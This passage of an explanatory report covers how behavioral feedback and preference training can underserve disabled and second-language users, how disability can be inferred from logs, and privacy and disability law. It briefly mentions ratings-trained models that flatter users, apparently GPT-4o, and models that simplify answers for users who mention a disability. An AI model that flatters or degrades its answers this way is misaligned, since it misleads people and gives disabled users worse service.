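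In one simulation with 100 users, half of them used "good" and "bad" words with their meanings reversed, and the method learned to separate the two groups. J is negative in cases like this, so the method could in principle correct misreadings that dividing by a usual rate does not. In another simulation, based on reactions to Facebook news posts, the method served readers of five news outlets more evenly than rewards based on emoji reactions or comments did.

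Maghakian and colleagues also used data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. Their method produced 7% more clicks, 3% more likes and 7% more dislikes than the company's hand-built reward, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In their discussion, the researchers describe this as outperforming the hand-built reward, though the results support only a tie. A tie is still useful, because engineers had developed the hand-built reward through much trial and error.

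In a separate comparison, the personalized method reduced dislikes by 8% from the baseline, while a system trained on clicks raised them by 31%. An earlier version of the personalized method that did not distinguish strong dislike from strong interest raised dislikes by 34%. The production data contained no information about users, so nobody can tell which groups benefited.

The original method had no guarantee of finding good choices. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) provided one for single interactions in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. Under their assumptions, the average gap between the method's choices and the best possible ones shrinks toward zero as interactions accumulate. They tested their method on handwritten digits and on replies from a language model playing satisfied and dissatisfied users.

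The same four researchers extended the method to conversations in which users react only at the end (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*). In their simulation, the feedback's meaning was reversed in 30% of episodes, and the method approached an average reward of 0.70, out of a possible 0.73. On two-turn dialogues about booking restaurants and films, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

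The simulation had five actions and two kinds of user, and the training curve still ran to 40,000 episodes. An assistant has far more possible answers and far more kinds of user. The method also has to try choices at random while it learns, which carries little risk when it is choosing a picture but more when it is answering a question about medication.

### Protecting groups in preference training

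Even when every user's behavior is interpreted correctly, the majority's preferences can still outweigh the minority's. Recommender researchers have tried giving niche users more weight or training for worst-case performance, and language-model researchers have adapted both ideas to reward models. Most of their methods require a group label for each person, at least during training.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains one assistant to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a reward learned from people's judgments.) Its objective is to find the model that maximizes

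the lowest average reward of any group − β × distance from the original model

The second term limits how far training can change the assistant.

In the earlier example, 970 sighted users accept tables 60% of the time and lists 50%, while 30 screen-reader users accept tables 20% of the time and lists 80%. Without its second term, the objective is highest when the assistant gives a table 43% of the time and a list 57%. Both groups then accept 54% of answers. Compared with always giving tables, screen-reader users accept about 10 more answers and sighted users accept about 55 fewer. That may be fair if a wide table makes an answer unusable for screen-reader users and a list only slightly annoys sighted users. But acceptance rates don't measure how much each person minds, and the method would give the same mix of tables and lists if there were three screen-reader users instead of 30.

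*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) proposes a compromise that gives lagging groups more weight without ignoring the others. If two groups have alignment scores of 0.8 and 0.6 out of 1, the formula gives them weights of 12% and 88%. On survey questions about people's opinions, this improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over simple averaging. It also kept overall scores above those of max-min training in most tests. The models were small, with up to 3 billion parameters, and another model predicted each group's opinions.

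Small groups also have too little data for a good reward model of their own. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that max-min training served the majority and minority similarly only once the minority reached about 20%. Their alternative learns the features of good answers from everyone, and learns separately for each group only how much each feature matters. They tested it on film reviews, where the minority valued positive reviews as well as short ones, and on math problems, where the minority wanted detailed explanations.

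| Minority's share of data | Reviews: max-min | Reviews: shared features | Math: max-min | Math: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The numbers are the minority's average scores. With perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences, they would be 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for math. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but on math problems it did worse than max-min training when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. The groups were artificial and had some tastes in common, whereas a blind user's need for a table in another form may have no counterpart in the majority's data.

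Personalizing the reward model does not remove the problem either. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) compared reward models on users with common and rare preferences. On one dataset, a standard model predicted 88% of the majority's choices and 57% of the minority's, while one personalized model predicted 89% and 34%.

Their own method first trains specialist models for the majority and minority, then trains a single model to reproduce how strongly the relevant specialist prefers one answer to another. It reached 91% for the majority and 75% for the minority. Simply giving the minority's data more weight did almost as well, at 90% and 73%. The single model needs each user's identifier and history but not a group label, so it suits users who don't want to disclose a disability. It offers little to new users, who have little or no history.

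*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also avoids group labels in training. Software sorts comparisons into clusters with similar preferences, and each cluster gets its own reward model. This cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The study used 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20, so it is weak evidence about small minorities.

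A person can belong to several groups at once, such as blind people and people reading in a second language. There would soon be too little data to train a separate model for every combination. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents GLHF, a method that learns one system for overlapping groups and can give their members different answers. The method compares how well each group does with how well that group would have done under the best single policy for it.

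In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the best policy for the worst-served group would have been 28% better than what a standard method gave it. With GLHF, the difference was 8%. GLHF requires data on each person's groups both in training and in use, which raises questions of consent. Its guarantee is also weaker for small groups. Reaching the same error bound takes about ten times as much total data for a group with 1% of users as for one with 10%.

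All these methods protect a group only if its reward measures what developers think it measures. Suppose a developer applies max-min training to hearts, and one group cannot make the long press needed to give one. That group's reward is zero whatever the assistant does, so it always counts as the worst-off group. Max-min training tries to raise the lowest reward, so it would stall for everyone.

### Asking people instead

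Developers can also rely less on behavioral traces, starting by making feedback controls that more people can use. The evidence on missed taps and unlabeled buttons suggests a large button with a text label, well away from other buttons, that works with one tap or key press and is easy to undo. It should not need a long press or have a time limit. After a thumbs-down, developers could ask whether the answer was wrong or just hard to read, since the rating can mean either.

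Such a control addresses missing preferences. In the first weighting example, version A wins if the small group's J rises from 0.02 to just above 0.063, so a modest improvement could matter. But few people rate answers even when it's easy, and asking more often would interrupt everyone. Each request would take longest for people who have to listen to it or scan to a button. Training on ratings can also reward flattery, as it probably did with GPT-4o.

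Paid panels of disabled people and second-language readers give developers judgments that don't depend on who happens to press a button. Panel members can compare answers for training, which raises their group's share of the data. They can also use the product normally and then rate each answer, which lets the developer estimate *a*, *b* and J for their group and correct the logs of other members:

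satisfaction = (observed rate − *b*) / J

In the earlier example, most users and second-language readers both copied 12% of answers. For most users, *b* was 0.05 and J was 0.10, so the formula gives a satisfaction rate of 70%. For second-language readers, *b* was 0.09 and J was 0.06, which gives 50%. The correction works even when J is negative, but it is impossible when J is 0 and magnifies every error when J is close to 0. If J is 0.02, an error of one percentage point in *b* changes the estimated satisfaction rate by 50 percentage points.

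Panels, like audits, are expensive because each group needs its own large sample. A flat fee per comparison would underpay slow typists. A person who writes 1.7 words a minute needs almost 12 minutes for a 20-word explanation that a touch typist finishes in about 21 seconds. Paying members of rare groups more gives other people a reason to pretend to belong, but strict checks could exclude real members whose behavior looks odd. A panel's estimates also go out of date when the company moves a button or redesigns a page.

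Before a release, a company can use a panel to compare the new version with the old one and report the results for each group. This can reveal that a version with better overall figures is worse for screen-reader users, although it doesn't correct the reward. The company then has to decide how large a loss would block the release.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a company tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference. Reporting only the worst group's score has a related problem. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines how gains for the worst group depend on which group happens to be lowest and how many groups the researchers define.

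For example, suppose 20 groups are all 80% satisfied and the company surveys 100 people from each. By chance, the lowest result will typically be about 72% or 73%. If the company then makes a change that has no effect and surveys the lowest-scoring group again, its score will probably return to about 80%, and the change will look like a success. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing the groups before the test and confirming any large gain or loss with new participants.

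## Whether a system should know that a user is disabled

A company that needs to know who uses a screen reader, for training or an audit, could ask people, receive a signal from their devices, or infer it from their logged interactions. Each method would give the company information that people may have good reason to keep private.

### Signs of illness in search logs

Companies may already hold enough data to infer some disabilities. *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz, 2018) looked for signs of Parkinson's disease, which can cause tremors and cognitive decline, in 18 months of US Bing searches. Microsoft routinely collects these logs to improve search results, and behavioral rewards use the same kind of data.

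The researchers studied 31.3 million people who had searched for symptoms of Parkinson's. They counted the 703 who had typed something like "just diagnosed with parkinsons" as having the disease, and the rest as not having it. They then trained a classifier on people's search terms, repeated queries, mouse movements, and estimated age and gender. They treated small back-and-forth pointer movements, up to 20 pixels each way, as tremors.

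At a false alarm rate of 1% among people without a stated diagnosis, the classifier found 42% of the 703. At 0.1%, it found 35%. The most informative features were the time between repeated queries and the share of queries that were repeats, followed by the number and frequency of tremors. So a repeated search, which a product might count as a sign of bad results, was also evidence of a brain disease.

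The classifier was much better at finding patterns across millions of people than at diagnosing one of them. Even at the 0.1% false-positive rate, it would flag about 243 of the 703 people along with some 31,300 others. Some of the others probably had Parkinson's and never said so in a Bing search, but White and colleagues had no clinical diagnoses to check against, so the true error rate is unknown.

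Newer studies have found signs of Parkinson's in much smaller amounts of data. In *Quantifying device type and handedness biases*, Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues (2025) gave 251 people mouse, keyboard and memory tasks that took less than 15 minutes. Their best model correctly classified 86% of the people who said they had or suspected Parkinson's, and 92% of the others. In *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied everyday typing, which is harder to interpret than set tasks. They linked day-to-day variation in how long people held down keys to how much they said Parkinson's affected them.

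Detecting signs of illness in cursor movements or typing could help people get diagnosed earlier, and *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals* suggests offering screening to those who opt in. But *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* warns that typing patterns can also reflect pain, depression, medication or device habits. The same software could therefore expose one person's illness and wrongly attribute an illness to another.

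Correcting the reward signal can create sensitive records even if the company never asks users whether they are disabled. To compare people with their own past behavior, the company has to store how fast each of them usually reads or how often they miss a button. If someone's reading time doubles over a year, that record may show that their health has changed.

### Why websites can't simply ask the browser

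Browsers generally don't reveal whether a screen reader is running. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2020) tells designers of web standards not to let sites detect assistive technology without the user's consent. This applies even to features meant to help disabled people. The concern is that a site could refuse or restrict service to the people it detects, and that the information could reach others, including governments, who wish them harm.

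This protection has gaps. W3C's *Self-Review Questionnaire*, a privacy checklist for the same designers, notes that unusual interaction patterns can reveal assistive technology. A malicious site could also give screen readers different content than what is on the display, then infer from a visitor's behavior which version they received.

Some screen readers are easier to detect than others. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of login security for screen-reader users, confirmed that a site can detect ChromeVox, which runs as a browser extension. But only 3.7% of respondents to WebAIM's 2026 survey commonly use ChromeVox, and the more popular JAWS and NVDA run outside the browser.

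Phone apps can learn more than websites can about a user's assistive technology. A commenter on *There isn’t some way to know when—…?*, a CSS-Tricks article opposing screen-reader detection, pointed out that Apple's and Google's systems already notify apps of some actions specific to assistive technology. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 54.8% of respondents preferred an app to a website for tasks such as banking and shopping. The browser rule doesn't protect them when they use an app.

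### Apple's signal and the reaction to it

In 2019, Apple added a setting called "Accessibility Events" to VoiceOver, its screen reader, and turned it on by default. AppleVis' *Apple Shares Information on its New Accessibility Events Feature* (2019) reports that many blind users objected because they believed their devices would now reveal to websites that they were blind.

Apple replied that the switch did nothing unless the user also turned on a separate developer setting, which was off by default. With both on, according to Apple's *About Accessibility Events*, a site could learn that some assistive technology was active, but not which kind, and only when the person tried to operate certain custom controls, such as a slider. So the CSS-Tricks article was wrong to say that devices were already broadcasting people's disabilities. Apple soon merged the switch into the developer setting. The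 group drafting the underlying standard replaced the events with others that, according to W3C, don't reveal the use of assistive technology.

Blind users disagreed about the feature. One accessibility consultant on AppleVis welcomed the idea that sites might let screen-reader users skip CAPTCHAs, but feared that developers would send blind visitors to separate, inferior sites. Another commenter said he gladly tells people he is blind but did not want his device to do it for him.

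Surveys suggest that most screen-reader users would accept detection. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #5 Results*, from 2014, 78.4% of respondents were very or somewhat comfortable with letting websites detect their screen reader. The figure rose to 86.5% if detection made the site more accessible. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #8 Results*, from 2019, the figures were 62.5% and 72.9%.

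Little of this decline seems to come from a change in who answered. Respondents without disabilities, many of them probably developers, were less comfortable with detection, and they rose from 5% to 12% of the sample. If attitudes within each group had stayed the same, the share of respondents who were "very comfortable" would have fallen from 54% to about 52%, but it fell to 39%. The dispute over Apple's feature, a few months before the 2019 survey, may have made people warier. WebAIM did not ask about detection in its 2026 survey.

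Respondents volunteered in both years, so they may not represent all screen-reader users. A majority also can't consent for everyone else, and 18.1% of the 2019 respondents were "not at all comfortable". Zehe, in *why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing*, found the 2014 results shocking and thought the proportions should have been reversed. He used assistive technology himself and worked for a browser maker.

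### Detecting people or asking them

If a product could reliably tell who uses a screen reader, an assistant could give those users lists instead of wide tables, and an editor could give them longer to accept a suggestion. The company could also compare their results with other people's across the whole product instead of recruiting hundreds of volunteers. Without that information, companies keep improving their products with data from which they can learn little about these users in particular. A rule meant to protect these users by withholding it can therefore also let other people's behavior outweigh theirs.

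Guessing from behavioral traces whether a user is disabled is a poor substitute for a reliable signal. Suppose 0.5% of users use a screen reader, and 60% of them are satisfied, compared with 80% of everyone else. Software correctly flags 90% of the screen-reader users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Because the others far outnumber them, only 31% of the flagged people actually use a screen reader. About 74% of the flagged group would be satisfied, so an audit would show a gap of six percentage points instead of 20.

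Developers also may not use the information well. One AppleVis commenter pointed out that developers can already describe images and make controls work without a mouse, and doubted that those who don't would start because they had detected a screen reader. They might build a separate version instead. The CSS-Tricks article argues that such versions become limited and out of date. In WebAIM's surveys, the share of respondents who seldom or never used a text-only or screen-reader version rose from 29.3% in 2014 to 45.4% in 2019.

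The article also warns that companies could store a disability label with a person's name, then sell it, leak it or pass it to insurers. *Broken Access* adds that criminals may look for blind people, expecting them to be easier targets. These warnings describe possible harms without measuring how often they occur.

For language models, there is more direct evidence that knowing about a disability can make service worse. As described earlier, models simplified their answers after users mentioned a disability, and a permanent label in the model's input could have the same effect in every conversation. A company could give the label only to its auditors, but then the model couldn't use it to adapt its answers.

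Asking people what they need avoids much of this. A setting such as "avoid wide tables" or "use plain English" doesn't require anyone to say why they want it. Sighted people and native speakers may choose the same settings, so choosing one reveals little about a person's health. For the same reason, settings don't help much in finding out whether blind people get worse service. Researchers can study that with a volunteer panel whose members agree to disclose their disabilities for that purpose.

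The drawback is that settings and panels don't reach everyone. People have to find a setting before they can use it, and most of the participants with dexterity impairments in the iPhone study described earlier didn't know about the accessibility settings they already had. If 2% of a product's 20,000 screen-reader users joined a panel, the company would have 400 people, about enough for the ten-task audit described earlier. The other 19,600 would benefit only if their needs resembled the panel's. Even so, settings and panels together provide most of what detection offers without labeling anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Automatic detection would add the most for people who need an adaptation but never find the setting.

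### What privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Its preamble counts information about disability as health data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the extra protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. A company that labels people as probable screen-reader users would therefore have difficulty arguing that it holds only click data. It is less clear whether raw mouse movements count as health data if the company never tries to infer anything from them.

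The EU AI Act's exception for correcting bias originally covered only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to other AI systems and models, which can include recommenders and chatbots. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the publication date as July 24, 2026, and the amendment took effect three days later.

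For these other systems, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The amendment specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", such as an assistant trained on users' reactions to its own answers.

The company must show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The amendment does not require these companies to look for bias.

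These conditions suit a limited audit better than a permanent label on a user's account, which would probably need explicit consent. If a panel of volunteers could reveal the same bias, a company might struggle to show that it needed data on everyone. The ban on access by other parties could make independent audits difficult. The provision is a few months old, so these interpretations are untested.

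According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing be kept strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to strong safeguards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, argues that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, mostly covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't apply to a search engine's logs. Some states have broader laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023, which covers health information that a company infers from other data.

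### Accessible in form, worse in quality

Even if a blind person can open an assistant, type a question and hear every word of the reply, the assistant could still serve them worse. It might give everyone wide tables because most users prefer tables, or give this person a simplified answer because they mentioned a screen reader.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, requires online shops, consumer banks and several other kinds of service to make their websites and apps perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. These rules clearly cover an unlabeled button in a shopping app. A correctly coded table would probably comply, even if it is tedious to hear through a screen reader. The act has no test that compares the quality of the answers different people get. Its list of services doesn't name AI assistants, though the act may cover the pages where consumers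 buy a subscription.

The EU's main directive on disability discrimination, from 2000, covers employment but not consumer services. It could apply to an employer's biased hiring software, but protection against discrimination by a chatbot depends largely on each country's own law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check for bias, but most general-purpose chatbots and recommenders are not in that category. EDRi notes that the amendment delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

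US law is worded more broadly. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) entitles disabled people to "full and equal enjoyment" of the services of businesses open to the public, and it prohibits ways of running a business that have the effect of discriminating against them. Read literally, this could cover a system that gives disabled users worse answers. But courts disagree about whether the ADA applies to businesses that exist only online, and some have held that it guarantees access to a product without regulating the product's content. In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), a federal appeals court allowed an insurer to sell policies with much lower coverage limits for AIDS than for other conditions, because people with AIDS could buy the same policies as everyone else.

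The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), under a law that covers programs receiving federal money. Tennessee had cut the hospital days its Medicaid program paid for from 20 to 14 a year. Disabled patients were more likely to need longer stays, but the court upheld the cut because they still had meaningful access to the same benefit. An AI company could argue that giving everyone a table also gives them the same benefit.

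The simplified answer would be harder to defend, because the company would give a disabled person less than it gives others who ask the same question. A user who objected to the table would more likely have to argue that offering a list is a reasonable modification, which the ADA can require. Both arguments appear to be untested for AI-generated answers. Both users would also need evidence, and a company that doesn't know which of its users are disabled may have none to disclose.
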